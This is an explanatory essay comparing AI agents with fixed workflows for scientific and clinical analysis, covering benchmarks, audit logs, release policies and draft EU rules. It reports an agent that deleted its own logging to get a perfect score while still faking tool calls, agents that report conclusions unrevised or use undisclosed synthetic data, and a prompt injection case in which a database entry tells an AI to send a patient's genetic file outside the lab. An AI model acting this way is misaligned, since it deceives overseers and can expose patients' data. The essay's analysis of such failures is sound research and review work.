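### Reading dark matter limits from 329 papers

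Physicists don't know what dark matter is, but their experiments rule out some possibilities. They usually publish the result as a curve on a graph. The horizontal axis is the mass of a hypothetical particle, the vertical axis is how strongly it interacts with ordinary matter, and the curve marks the edge of the excluded region. A public collection called AxionLimits holds over 600 of these curves, and one volunteer does most of the work. The volunteer has to find the right curve in each paper, read off its values and convert them to a standard quantity. The conversion is easy to get wrong because one paper may plot the interaction strength, another its square, and a third a decay rate.

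In *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, Lanqing Yuan and Karthik Ramanathan ran both an agent and a fixed pipeline on the same 329 papers for this task.

The pipeline can look for the curve in five places: data files that come with the paper, tables, the text, the line coordinates stored in a PDF figure, and an image of the figure. A model does much of the reading. Code then ranks the candidates by a fixed list of criteria, starting with whether the values are physically possible, and converts the top candidate using a reviewed set of formulas.

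The agent is a session of Claude Code with the paper, a 30-minute limit and a $10 budget. Its prompt lists the standard quantities and the collection's conventions but gives no method for reading the figure. The agent can write code to trace a curve, compare the result with a number quoted in the text, and try another method if the two don't match.

An extracted curve passes the pointwise test if at least 90% of the compared points are within a factor of two of the AxionLimits curve. For joint success, the mass range the two curves share must also make up more than 90% of each curve's range. The table gives the percentage of comparable curves that passed, and the estimated model cost per paper.

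| Model | Pointwise, agent | Pointwise, pipeline | Joint success, agent | Joint success, pipeline | Cost, agent | Cost, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.4 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 20.9 | $1.48 | $0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.6 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.5 | $0.99 | $0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 3.4 | $0.28 | $0.09 |

With each model, the agent succeeded at least two and a half times as often as the pipeline. The agent's higher cost doesn't explain the difference, because the agent with Opus 4.8 cost about as much as the pipeline with Fable 5 and succeeded more than twice as often. But the pipeline with Fable 5 succeeded 20.9% of the time, while the agent with Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, succeeded only 8.6% of the time.

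These percentages exclude papers that could not be compared fairly, often because the reference data was unusable. Out of all 329 papers, Fable 5 succeeded on 143 as an agent and 52 in the pipeline. Most of the gap came from wrong values rather than missing parts of the curve, since 64.0% of the agent's curves and 54.6% of the pipeline's covered the right masses.

#### Why the agent did better

Some of the pipeline's failures came from cases its designers hadn't planned for. One paper plotted a decay rate and gave the equation for converting it to an interaction strength. The pipeline reported the equation but left the values unconverted, while the agent converted them. Another figure had two similarly shaded regions, one from theory and one from X-ray observations. The pipeline returned the theoretical limit, which the text described. The agent told the regions apart by how a theoretical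 limit should change with mass, and returned the observed limit.

Yuan and Ramanathan's most detailed example involves a statistical convention. A lucky fluctuation can make an experiment's limit look stronger than its sensitivity justifies, so some physicists set a threshold and raise the limit wherever it falls below. The team behind an experiment called QUALIPHIDE-FIR did this. The pipeline read the plotted curve correctly but didn't apply the threshold, and only the agent recovered the adjusted limit. In this case the difference was small. The agent's curve was typically about 1% away from the team's own limit and the pipeline's about 7%, so both were well within a factor of two. (The team withdrew the preprint two days after the test.)

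#### Repeat runs

The agent was also more repeatable than the pipeline. Yuan and Ramanathan ran each design twice with Fable 5 on a random sample of 100 papers and compared each paper's typical error between the two runs. The error changed by less than about 7% on 81 of the agent's 92 comparable papers, but on only 49 of the pipeline's 96. The agent's error changed by 26% or more on seven papers. The two largest changes came from different choices about which physical scenario to report and how to rescale the values.

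The pipeline did worse because small differences in the model's output could change which candidate the ranking code selected. Over three runs, the pipeline switched sources at least once for 28% of papers, for example from the text to the figure. Some switches changed the error by a factor of up to about ten million. A fixed workflow can therefore vary more than an agent if the model's output determines which branch runs and the branches give different results.

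#### How far to trust the comparison

Yuan and Ramanathan refined the pipeline partly by studying its failures on benchmark papers. This should have helped the pipeline on those papers, so the agent's lead might be larger on new ones.

Other features of the test make the result harder to generalise. It involved only one pipeline, and a better one might close part of the gap. The agent handled unfamiliar figures, but it had some expert help with mistakes that people had foreseen. For instance, its prompt includes a warning about a factor of two that is easy to miss when converting one kind of interaction strength. Because the study compares whole systems, it can't show which part of either one mattered most.

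Some of the apparent errors are valid results that differ from the AxionLimits entry. In one paper, the agent chose an optimised limit where AxionLimits has the conservative one. Some AxionLimits entries combine several publications, so no system could match them from one paper. These mismatches make both designs look worse than they are, but are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points.

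### Replacing an agent with rules

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *NeuroPilot*. Their system prepares brain scans for research by identifying the type of scan in each series of images, converting the images to a standard format and choosing a processing pipeline. To measure how much the agent contributes, they replaced it with rules based on keywords and file headers and left the rest of the system unchanged. For two of the three tasks, they also tested better rules. The table gives the percentage of correct results or, for conversion, the percentage of people whose scans came out as valid data.

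| Task | Agent | Original rules | Better rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the type of scan (2,732 series) | 96.3 | 86.4 | 88.3 |
| Choose a pipeline (42 patterns of available data) | 100 | 81.0 | 100 |
| Convert to the standard format (1,600 people) | 94.9 | 86.6 | not tested |

The result for choosing a pipeline is weak evidence about agents. The original rules checked whether a type of scan was present, and replacing them with rules that checked whether it was usable closed the whole gap. Chen and colleagues also scored the choices against their own written policy, so any program that followed the policy would get 100%. They argue, correctly, that each new kind of faulty input would need another rule, but a lab that sees the same few faults repeatedly may be willing to write those rules.

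The scan types are better evidence. One of the original rules rejected every series with the tag "DERIVED", which discarded an entire research cohort's data. The agent classified the same series correctly. It's hard to know how much effort went into the rules, and a team presenting an agent has little reason to write the best rules it can. But manual improvements raised the rules' accuracy by only 1.9 points, leaving it 8 points below the agent's.

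In the conversion test, every run reported success with both designs, but the rules produced no valid data for about 214 of the 1,600 people, and the agent produced none for about 82. In one cohort, hidden characters in the scan headers had corrupted the accompanying files, and later programs skipped the affected scans without reporting an error.

This kind of silent loss isn't unique to fixed workflows. A coded check that counts the outputs, like the one in RADAgent, would catch much of it but wouldn't recover the missing scans. An agent might at least work out what went wrong. The test also counted a conversion as valid if it produced an image, whether or not the image was correct.

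### Building a whole analysis

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Virtual Neuroscientist*, gave agents a more open task. Their system, NEXUS, is a group of agents that write programs using a library of ready-made imaging functions. It received brain scans from 160 people and had to build an analysis that predicts a diagnosis. The researchers tested the analysis on 40 other people. They ran the experiment once for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and once for Alzheimer's disease.

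For comparison, they built four fixed workflows for each disorder. Each prepared the scans with a different standard software package and then searched automatically for the best predictive model. NEXUS and each fixed workflow ran five times.

The table compares NEXUS with the best fixed workflow. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs. AUC is the chance that the analysis gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 50% is no better than guessing.

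| Disorder | Measure | NEXUS (%) | Best fixed workflow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | AUC | 65.6 ± 3.7 | 62.6 ± 5.8 |
| ADHD | Accuracy | 65.4 ± 4.4 | 57.0 ± 3.7 |
| Alzheimer's | AUC | 93.0 ± 1.9 | 90.6 ± 1.6 |
| Alzheimer's | Accuracy | 84.5 ± 2.1 | 83.0 ± 1.9 |

NEXUS came first on every measure, but most of the leads are small. In a test on 40 people, one person is worth 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. The lead on Alzheimer's is therefore less than one person, and the lead on ADHD is three or four. The small test group also adds uncertainty that the ± figures don't include. An accuracy of 60% measured on 40 people has a standard error of nearly 8 points, and running the analysis again on the same 40 people doesn't reduce it. (Comparing both designs on the same people helps somewhat.)

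A bigger problem is that NEXUS had options the fixed workflows lacked. It could try up to three ways of preparing the scans, while each fixed workflow used one. It could also exclude poor scans from its training data, and its results on ADHD became much worse when Han and colleagues removed this step. A person could write both options into a fixed workflow. In all five ADHD runs, NEXUS ended up using a package that one of the fixed workflows also used, so a script that tried them all and dropped the bad scans might do about as well.

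In one ADHD run, the agents adapted usefully. They tried one package on ten people and abandoned it when all ten scans failed to line up with the standard brain template. They then tried another, with which nine of ten scans passed, but finally kept the package they had started with. This flexibility takes time, and an ADHD run took 54 hours on average and cost about $9 in model fees.

NEXUS also depended heavily on the functions people had prepared for it. In a smaller test with 20 people per disorder, removing this library of functions caused one of the largest drops in reliability. A version that could only call the tools one at a time, without writing programs to combine them, finished none of its ten runs.

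### When the built-in procedure is a general one

The fixed workflows discussed so far came from people who knew the particular task. Some AI systems instead have a built-in procedure for research in general. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (October 2026), Xie, Long and colleagues tested whether such a procedure helps a system explain data.

Each of the 300 tasks combined a mechanism from a published paper, such as molecules gradually blocking the surface of a catalyst, with measurement conditions from an unrelated real dataset. The results under those conditions were calculated from the mechanism. The AI system saw some of these results and had to propose an explanation in words. A separate model read only the explanation and predicted whether the outcome would rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changed. The score is the percentage of these predictions that were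 right.

All the AI systems in the table used GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex is OpenAI's general coding agent. AI-Scientist-v2 is designed to automate machine-learning research, and the test used only the part that generates ideas. AutoDiscovery searches for hypotheses whose test results are surprising. It needed about 112 model calls per task, so the researchers tried it on only 40 tasks.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
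|---|---|---|
| Codex, all tasks | 64.6 | 49.3 |
| AI-Scientist-v2, all tasks | 59.2 | 43.8 |
| Codex, 40 tasks | 47.1 | 35.8 |
| AutoDiscovery, the same 40 tasks | 27.5 | 27.1 |
| Correct explanation in words | 87.6 | 82.9 |
| Explanation from a different task | 38.1 | 39.9 |

Both systems with a research procedure scored below the general coding agent, and AutoDiscovery scored below even the explanations taken from other tasks. AutoDiscovery did better on a second measure, which penalises confident mistakes, because its explanations were often wrong or vague but less confidently wrong than those taken from other tasks.

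This shows that a procedure designed for research in general can make a good model worse at a particular task. I wouldn't take it as strong evidence against fixed workflows, because a model still makes many of the choices in both systems, and looking for surprising results is different from explaining a pattern.

Specific help worked better than general guidance. Xie and colleagues had code calculate in advance how the outcome varied with each condition, then gave the agents a summary. The summary raised the scores of two agents by 10 points each on the 40 tasks in this test. General written guidance from a pool of about 4,000 documents raised Codex's score by at most 1.5 points. A fixed first step can therefore help an agent even when nobody can specify the rest of the analysis in advance.

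### How much agents still need a method

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures this dependence by giving agents the same research task with less and less guidance. It tests 18 combinations of model and harness on 60 tasks in 11 scientific fields. One task provides measurements of a pattern that changes over time and asks the agent to predict its future state. The most detailed prompt gives the equation that governs the pattern, a numerical method for solving it and the formulas for each step. The second describes the type of equation and some suitable methods. The third gives only the data and the goal, and the fourth adds irrelevant information.

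The table shows the average score across all combinations and the scores of Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, the combination that did best without a method.

| Guidance | Average | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| General description of the method | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| Goal and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| Goal and data, plus irrelevant information | 27.0 | 50.4 |

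Almost all of the loss came from removing the detailed steps. Also removing the description of the method made little further difference. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents have more trouble turning a method into a working procedure than choosing one. This may be right, but in the example the second prompt also leaves out the exact equation, so the agent has to discover more about the problem as well as work out more of the solution.

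Agents also used the most tokens when given partial guidance. Compared with having the full method, they used 59% more tokens with a general description and 25% more with no method. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a partial description commits the agent to one approach but leaves it to reconstruct the missing details.

Stronger systems depended less on being given a method. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol kept 72% of its score when given only the goal and data, compared with 52% for the average system and 41% for the weakest. Without a method, Codex did about as well as the average system with full instructions. Newer models will probably need less guidance. The benchmark measures how much a method helps an agent, but it doesn't include a fixed workflow, so it can't show which design is better.

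### Which tasks suit each design

The case for an agent gets stronger as the inputs vary more, but an agent mostly adds cost when they hardly vary. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared an agent and a conventional script that both produced healthcare reports from a single, fairly stable web portal. The two were equally reliable, but a report cost 19 cents with the agent and 3 cents with the script.

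Fixed workflows can also be more accurate when their designers have seen what the inputs look like. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares hand-built workflows for a range of tasks with an agent that had the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The workflows were generally cheaper and more accurate. On questions about financial reports, the workflow got 75% right and the agent 32%, and the workflow cost about an eighth as much. The agent did better on some other tasks, such as puzzles about dates, where it scored 93% and the workflow 84%.

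The tasks are quite different, which may explain why this seems to contradict the dark matter study. Kumar and colleagues tuned each workflow on examples of the task it would face, and the questions in a benchmark tend to follow a common format. Yuan and Ramanathan also tuned their pipeline on benchmark papers, but each physics paper can present its result differently. DeepSeek-V3.1 is also an older model than Fable 5, and a stronger model might have narrowed the gap.

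A fixed workflow suits a known method, because a lab that can write down every step can usually turn the steps into code. If the inputs vary too much for fixed code, the lab can still give the written steps to an agent. In *StructureClaw* (2026), which covers structural engineering, all nine model configurations did better with a supplied workflow than with general tools alone. The two versions differed in several ways, so the workflow may not explain the whole gain. *TSFLab* (2026) describes a similar effect in forecasting research. When the developers removed the written guide, the agents completed fewer tasks, and every rejected attempt had split a standard dataset at the wrong points. With the guide and the rest of the system in place, a lightweight agent completed about as many tasks as stronger ones.

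That result also suggests that a lab with a weak model should fix as many steps in advance as it can. In the dark matter study, switching from the pipeline to the agent raised joint success by about 32 points with Fable 5 but only 5 with Haiku 4.5. A lab that can afford only a small model, or has to run one on its own computers to protect patients' data, therefore has less to gain from an agent.

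Good checks on the output help both designs. An agent can respond to a failed check by trying something else, although Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents often ignore evidence. A fixed workflow can use a failed check to decide which cases need more attention. An inexpensive workflow could run on every case and send only the failures to an agent, but this works only if the checks catch most of the failures. In the dark matter study, 148 of the pipeline's 261 comparable results with Fable 5 failed the pointwise test, while the pipeline's unit and convention checks flagged only 20 papers for human review.

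A fixed workflow is the better choice for a clinic that runs the same genetic test on thousands of patients, because the inputs are similar and the method is known. Suppose a check finds unusually low coverage in a gene, as happened with *U2AF1*, and nobody has written a procedure for finding the cause. An agent is then worth trying, because the clinic can often test the agent's explanation by correcting the suspected fault and rerunning the workflow.

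## Auditing a run and deciding which results to release

Suppose an inspector asks a clinic to justify the list of variants in one patient's report. If a fixed workflow produced the list, the clinic can show that a bioinformatician approved version 12 of the workflow and that this patient's sample went through that version without failing a check. If an agent produced the list, it worked out the analysis for that patient, so nobody approved the plan beforehand and somebody has to read the record of that particular run.

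### Reviewing once or reviewing every run

With many patients, reviewing a fixed workflow can take far less work than reading every agent run. Suppose a careful review of the workflow takes 80 hours and reading one patient's agent run takes half an hour. For fewer than 160 patients, reading the runs takes less time. With 5,000 patients a year, it takes 2,500 hours, more than one full-time job. The fixed workflow still needs monitoring, but if its checks flag 2% of the samples and each takes half an hour to investigate, that adds only 50 hours a year.

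The clinic could read a random sample of the agent's runs instead. But if it reads 100 runs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or 150 wrong reports a year. A sample also can't justify the one report the inspector asked about.

If a workflow is reviewed only once, an error the reviewer misses affects every patient, as the faulty reference genome did in the *U2AF1* case. Someone who reads every run has more chances to notice such a problem, if they can stay attentive over hundreds of runs. A new version of the aligner or a new kind of sample requires another review.

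### What the log has to hold

In a fixed workflow, a value and a written rule explain why a step ran. For example, the tumour route ran because the route field contained "tumour". In an agent, the model chose the step after reading everything in its input, so the log needs at least:

- the exact text the model received, including the instructions and tool descriptions
- the model's version and settings
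- the model's full output
- what the harness did with that output, such as running the call or blocking it at a schema gate
- the version, inputs and outputs of the tool that ran.

The exact text the model received matters because a log of the whole run may contain information, such as the low coverage figure for *U2AF1*, that the harness removed before the model made its choice.

The agent also has to be unable to change the log or the code that writes it. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) recounts an experiment with a coding agent that could modify its own code. Researchers scored the agent on how rarely its model pretended to call a tool. The code logged a marker at each real call, the model copied that marker into its text whenever it faked a call, and a script counted the copies. The agent removed the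 logging, so the script found no copies and gave it a perfect score, although the model was still faking calls.

A model often gives a reason for its choice, such as "I ran a second variant caller because coverage was low". This is useful to a reader, but the reason is also generated text and may not describe what led the model to run the tool. Agents' actions do not always match what they write. Zhou cites a study of 800 runs in which the most common failure, found in 82.5% of the analyses, was that the agent identified a flaw in its own work and then reported the conclusion unrevised.

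With a complete log, the clinic can test a stated reason. It can take the saved text from just before the call, replace the low coverage figure with a normal one, and run the model 20 times on each version. If the model selects the second caller equally often, low coverage probably wasn't the reason. This works only while the same model is available, and it tests one possible cause at a time.

A lab that uses several systems also needs to be able to link their logs. W3C PROV is a general standard for describing where data came from and what people or programs did to it. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, extends it to cover an agent's prompts, responses and decisions, and links these to the rest of the workflow and its results. It collects some of this information through the Model Context Protocol while the workflow runs. If one agent misreads a coverage report and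 a second agent relies on its summary, the lab can use the linked records to start from the bad response and look for every later result that depended on it. The developers tested such searches on a workflow that ran across several facilities, including cloud machines and supercomputers.

### Replaying and forking a run

*R-LAM* (Sureshkumar, 2026) describes a small Python framework that makes an agent's runs easier to audit. The model can only propose actions, each as a record with seven fields. Ordinary code checks the record, runs the action and logs what happened. The table shows an example record for one variant-calling step.

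| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| ID | Action 14 |
| Type | Run a tool |
| Inputs | Patient 7's sorted alignment, GRCh38 |
| Parameters | Keep variants found in at least 5% of reads |
| Preconditions | The alignment file exists |
| Effects | Creates a variant file |
| Metadata | Time, software environment, model settings |

The log, which Sureshkumar calls a trace, is a dependency graph that grows as the agent works. Each node records one action, its outputs and whether it succeeded. Failed actions stay in the graph, and an action that recovers from a failure links back to the failed action. An auditor can therefore see, for example, that the third attempt worked and what went wrong in the first two.

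R-LAM treats any action missing from the trace as if it had never happened. That is a sensible rule for deciding which results to trust, but if an agent deletes a file through a route R-LAM doesn't log, the rule can't restore it.

R-LAM can use the trace to replay or fork a run. In a replay, R-LAM goes through the graph in order and rebuilds the result from the saved outputs. In a fork, a researcher changes one action, and R-LAM reuses everything before it. For example, a bioinformatician could change the threshold in action 14 from 5% to 10% and keep the existing alignment. The original trace doesn't change, so the lab can compare the two branches.

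Conveniently, neither operation needs the model's reasoning, but this also means a replay can't show whether the model would choose the same actions again. Nor can it show whether the tools would give the same outputs, because they don't run. A lab can repeat a run in several ways, and what a match shows depends on the method.

| What runs again | What the lab takes from the log | What a match shows |
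|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Every output | The log is complete enough to rebuild the result |
| The tools | The model's choices | The tools still give the same outputs |
| One model call | Everything before that call | The model still makes that choice |
| The whole run | The question and the data | The agent reaches the same result again |

Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, stored every prompt and answer from 540 runs involving language models, and an automated audit used the stored answers to reproduce all 540 runs byte for byte. Separately, they sent 16 prompts to the models six times each. The decisions stayed the same, but the wording varied because the state of the server's cache depended on the order of the calls. They point out that runs with commercial models are reproducible only from the stored answers.

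In R-LAM's own very small test, a script, a plain agent and an agent inside R-LAM each trained a simple classifier on a standard breast cancer dataset in five actions. All three reached the same accuracy. R-LAM logged all five actions and the plain agent logged none, but the plain agent had no logging built in, so this only confirms that R-LAM's logging works. In the results table, the plain agent is also listed as preserving its failed actions, but according to the text it left no structured record of them. It's unclear how well R-LAM would work for runs with hundreds of actions or, because it assumes deterministic tools, for tools whose outputs vary.

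### Deciding whether to release a result

Even with a complete log, the clinic must still decide whether to send out the report. In October 2026, Acharya and colleagues tested several ways of making that decision. A harness around the workflow controls which results anyone may use, and it doesn't allow a result to be used just because an output file exists.

Each of the two workflows has a shared first step and two branches that end in separate results. One summarises a published table comparing 28 ways of calling variants, and the other calculates the course of two simulated epidemics.

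Variant callers often search slightly beyond the target regions of the genome, and this extra margin is called padding. In one practice case, the working copy of the table had the labels for 50 and 100 base pairs of padding swapped for one of the methods. All seven steps still passed their required checks, and the draft report listed 50 as the best padding. When a correction to the table arrived, the harness used its record of dependencies to invalidate and recompute everything built from the old table, which changed the best padding to 100.

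The main test had 60 cases, with ten of each of these kinds:

- no fault
- a harmless change, such as different units
- an error in one of the two results
- an outdated input
- an error in a shared step, which spoils both results
- a late notice that something earlier was wrong.

Each case required two results, for a total of 120, and faults affected 55 of them. Afterwards, a separate program calculated the right answers and marked each result. The table shows how each release policy performed. "Validators" are checks that the harness can add during a run. Cost is in the study's own units.

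| Policy | Correct results delivered (of 120) | Wrong results released | Validators added | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run all checks, stop everything at a failure | 48 | 0 | Built in | 13.00 |
| Run all checks, stop only the affected branch | 64 | 0 | Built in | 15.50 |
| Fixed rules with repairs | 83 | 37 | 0 | 11.07 |
| Risk estimate from the result's own checks | 51 | 0 | 235 | 15.80 |
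| Risk estimate that also uses earlier steps | 100 | 0 | 248 | 19.65 |
| Validate every candidate | 112 | 0 | 359 | 25.17 |
| Validate at random | 101 | 3 | 251 | 21.76 |

The study's design explains much of the difference between 37 wrong results and none. The fixed rules were supposed to add validators when a required check came close to failing, but that never happened, so the policy ran without any validators. The researchers also chose errors that the required checks would miss, and wrote the validators themselves. They added the policy of validating every candidate only after seeing the first results. The test shows that a workflow can pass all its required checks and still produce many wrong results, but it can't show how often validators would catch an error that nobody had planned for.

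No errors appeared in the 119 results released under full validation, but if those results were independent, a true error rate of up to about 2.5% would still be compatible with seeing none. They weren't fully independent, so the uncertainty is larger.

Provenance was useful even without validators. Under the fixed rules, all ten results affected by an outdated input came out correct because the provenance record showed that a newer version of the input existed and the harness recomputed the results.

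The policies based on risk release a result only if its estimated chance of being wrong, *p*, is low enough. Failing to deliver a correct result costs 30 units. Releasing a wrong one costs 150 more, because the user still lacks a correct result and now has a misleading one. Releasing therefore has an expected cost of 180*p* and withholding costs 30, so the harness releases the result if

*p* < 30/180 = 1/6

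The harness can also run a validator first and update *p* with the outcome. When the estimate included evidence from earlier steps, this policy used 31% fewer validators and cost 22% less than validating everything, but it delivered 12 fewer correct results. Acharya and colleagues couldn't show that it picked the right results to check. Random validation, with almost the same number of validators, released three wrong results, a difference of three that could be due to chance.

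Without evidence from earlier steps, the estimate did badly on the variant-calling table. It released only 2 of 60 results, which kept the number of released errors low, but it withheld all 20 results that had no fault.

In some runs, language models chose repairs from a fixed menu and approved or rejected each result before release. The main test used three small open-weight models, with between 24 and 70 billion parameters. None improved on the same policy without a model, and one, Gemma 3, reduced the number of correct results from 100 to 84. Two commercial models that the team added later made no difference.

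This is only weak evidence about open-ended agents, because the models couldn't choose tools, write code or change the plan. They had even less freedom as reviewers, since they received only results that had already passed every blocking check and were instructed to approve them unless the evidence pointed to a problem. The three models approved all 846. In practice runs under the fixed rules, which used an earlier version of the instructions, the reviewer answered "uncertain" whenever the optional checks hadn't run, so the system released nothing. Answering that way would have blocked both the 37 wrong results and the 83 correct ones.

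### Reviewing each tool once and each number every time

When an agent writes its own code, the reviewer has new code to read for every result. Zhou's pipeline, from November 2026, reduces this work by keeping the tools its agents write. The agents analyse data from IXPE, a satellite that measures the polarisation of X-rays from objects such as black holes. When they need a tool that doesn't exist, one agent writes it along with tests. Once the tool passes review, later analyses can reuse it.

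The review has two stages. First, automatic checks run the tests twice, look for placeholder code, and search the text for 35 phrases that often accompany invented results. Then a model reads the code and judges whether the tests are good enough. This model comes from a different company than the model that wrote the code. If the tool passes both stages, the agents can use it, and a person decides whether to add it to a trusted collection.

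To measure how well this works, Zhou planted 65 defects in the toolkit, including invented values, a reversed sign, a confusion of degrees with radians, and tests that could never fail. The automatic checks stopped 18, and the reviewing model stopped 46 of the other 47. The defect that got through was a test that checked nothing. The model rejected the same code in two later runs, so its verdict can vary from run to run.

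The reviewer stopped 64 of 65 planted defects but also rejected 40 of 69 sound changes. If 50 of every 1,000 changes were defective, the pipeline would stop about 49 of them at these rates, along with about 551 sound ones, so only 8% of its rejections would involve the kinds of defect that were planted. Rejecting a sound change can still be useful, because most of the objections to sound changes named real weaknesses, usually in the tests, and the agent can fix the code and resubmit it up to four times. But in 3 of 10 trials with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the code, the agent used up all its submissions without getting the tool approved.

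Zhou also tried seven other reviewing models. All eight caught between 31 and 46 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 sound changes. Zhou chose the strictest model. The catch rate may be somewhat too high, because 11 of the planted defects were errors that the pipeline's reviewer had already objected to in earlier work.

The second safeguard applies to every report. When an agent submits one, a program accepts a number only if at least one of these is true:

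- The number appears in the recorded output of a toolkit tool that the report cites.
- The number appears in the original research request.
- The report gives the number's location in a cited paper.

Shell command output, web pages, failed tool calls and runs on synthetic data don't count. In one run, an agent calculated two polarisation values in a shell session because no approved tool could fit the required model. The final report listed both as not measured. The agent in charge had left them out because the calculation didn't subtract the background, but the rule against shell output would also have excluded them.

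The instructions treat an admitted failure as an acceptable outcome, which helps. Zhou cites a test in which seven models worked with missing or insufficient data. The models used synthetic data without disclosing it in 20.6% of runs when the instructions forbade them to report a failure, and in 3.2% when they could report one. They still produced synthetic data in more than half of the runs when they could report a failure, so the permission mostly made them more likely to disclose it.

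The rule shows where a number came from but not whether it is correct. It would accept a real value copied from the wrong row of a tool's output. It also doesn't check a number against the text of the cited paper, because text extracted from PDF files is unreliable. In a survey of 29 observations, the pipeline reported a very strong correlation between polarisation and the hardness of the X-rays. Every number in that result could pass the rule, but the pipeline hadn't detected that gas had absorbed much of the softer radiation from one source, which made two of the observations look harder than they should.

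Human-written tools can also contain mistakes. During the project, a person found that the trusted code had mistakenly left out one of the satellite's three detectors. Reusing a reviewed tool saves work, but it also repeats any mistake in the tool.

In other systems, a statement can also link to a source and still be inaccurate. Kosmos, an AI system for research, links every statement in its reports to a paper or an analysis. Independent scientists checked 102 of these statements and judged 79.4% to be accurate, according to Zhou.

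### When regulators prefer fixed behaviour

Companies that make medicines in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), and inspectors check that they do. In July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a new part of the GMP guidelines that covers artificial intelligence. RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* reports that inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) developed the annex with PIC/S, a scheme through which national inspectorates cooperate.

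PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* is much stricter about critical uses, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models that don't learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. Language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Setting the temperature to zero wouldn't change this, because the draft names language models explicitly. In less critical uses, a qualified person has to make sure the output is suitable.

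The draft requires companies to review each model it allows once and then monitor it. The company first writes down what the model is for and what inputs to expect. It then tests the model against criteria set beforehand, which must require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Once the model is in use, the company monitors its performance and checks whether the inputs still resemble those in the tests. If the model, the system or the process changes, the company decides whether to test again.

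The other kind of audit applies when the company has tested the model less because a person makes the final decision. The company must then keep records of the human review, which may mean checking every output. A clinic would have to do something similar with an agent that makes a new plan for each patient.

The draft also asks companies to record which features of the data led to a decision. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that language models conflict with this requirement because they generate explanations after the decision.

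The restriction on language models may not last. EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 public comments in its notes from a February meeting. ISPE, an industry body for pharmaceutical engineering, asked for rules, rather than a ban, on using probabilistic and adaptive models in critical applications. EMA then organised a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 on possible safeguards. One question in the announcement, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, is whether some critical decisions would remain unsuitable for these models under any combination of safeguards and human oversight.

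Annex 22 isn't final yet. In February, EMA expected to publish it by the end of 2026, but the minutes of a meeting on 16 June give early 2027 (EMA, 2026). *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026), in the trade newsletter Pharmaceutical Online, still called it a draft on 17 November.

Even the current draft may allow a company to use a language model to help write a workflow. Suppose a model writes the code for a quality test, and engineers then correct, test and freeze it. No language model runs when the company tests a batch of medicine, so the ordinary rules for computer systems would probably apply. The draft doesn't mention this case, so a company would be wise to ask its inspectors before relying on this interpretation.

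## What fixed control prevents, and what it does not

Fixed steps can prevent some harm because they limit what a model can do, whereas an audit log usually shows what went wrong only after a run. How much harm fixed steps prevent depends on whether it comes from hostile outsiders, actions nobody planned, or a model whose aims differ from its users'.

### Text that a model mistakes for an instruction

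Suppose an agent investigating the cause of a patient's anaemia looks up a variant in a public database. Someone has added an instruction to that entry for AI systems to send the patient's alignment file to an outside address "for verification". The harness adds the entry to the history, as it does with any tool output. The model now has the lab's request and the stranger's instruction in one stream of text, with only its training to help it tell which to follow. If it follows the wrong one and has a tool for uploading files, the patient's genetic data leaves the lab.

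Security researchers call this prompt injection. Its effects can also be much less dramatic. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a sentence in a paper can bias a literature summary towards the attacker's view, and a sentence in a dataset's README can make an agent drop inconvenient rows. Research agents are especially exposed because they spend so much of their time reading other people's documents.

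*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took a harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. For example, a marketing email could make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

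These attackers had the advantage of seeing the conversation and knowing exactly which action to trigger. But a real attacker can leave hostile text in many places. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

If the hostile sentence is in the note that the clinic's fixed workflow uses to choose between its inherited and tumour routes, it can't add an upload, because neither route contains one. In a workflow with 24 possible runs, an attacker can at most choose among those 24.

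That choice can still do harm. A note containing "treat this sample as inherited" could lead the model to send a tumour sample down the wrong route, and the model's answer would still fit the schema. A free-text slot gives the attacker more ways to do harm. The draft report might repeat a false claim from the note, and if another model reads the draft, the hostile text could influence that model too.

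Agents are also easier to attack when the user leaves more decisions to them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups requests by how much they leave open. A standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". It succeeded 63.9% and 43.3% of the time on the two groups of more specific requests.

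### Choosing the plan before reading the data

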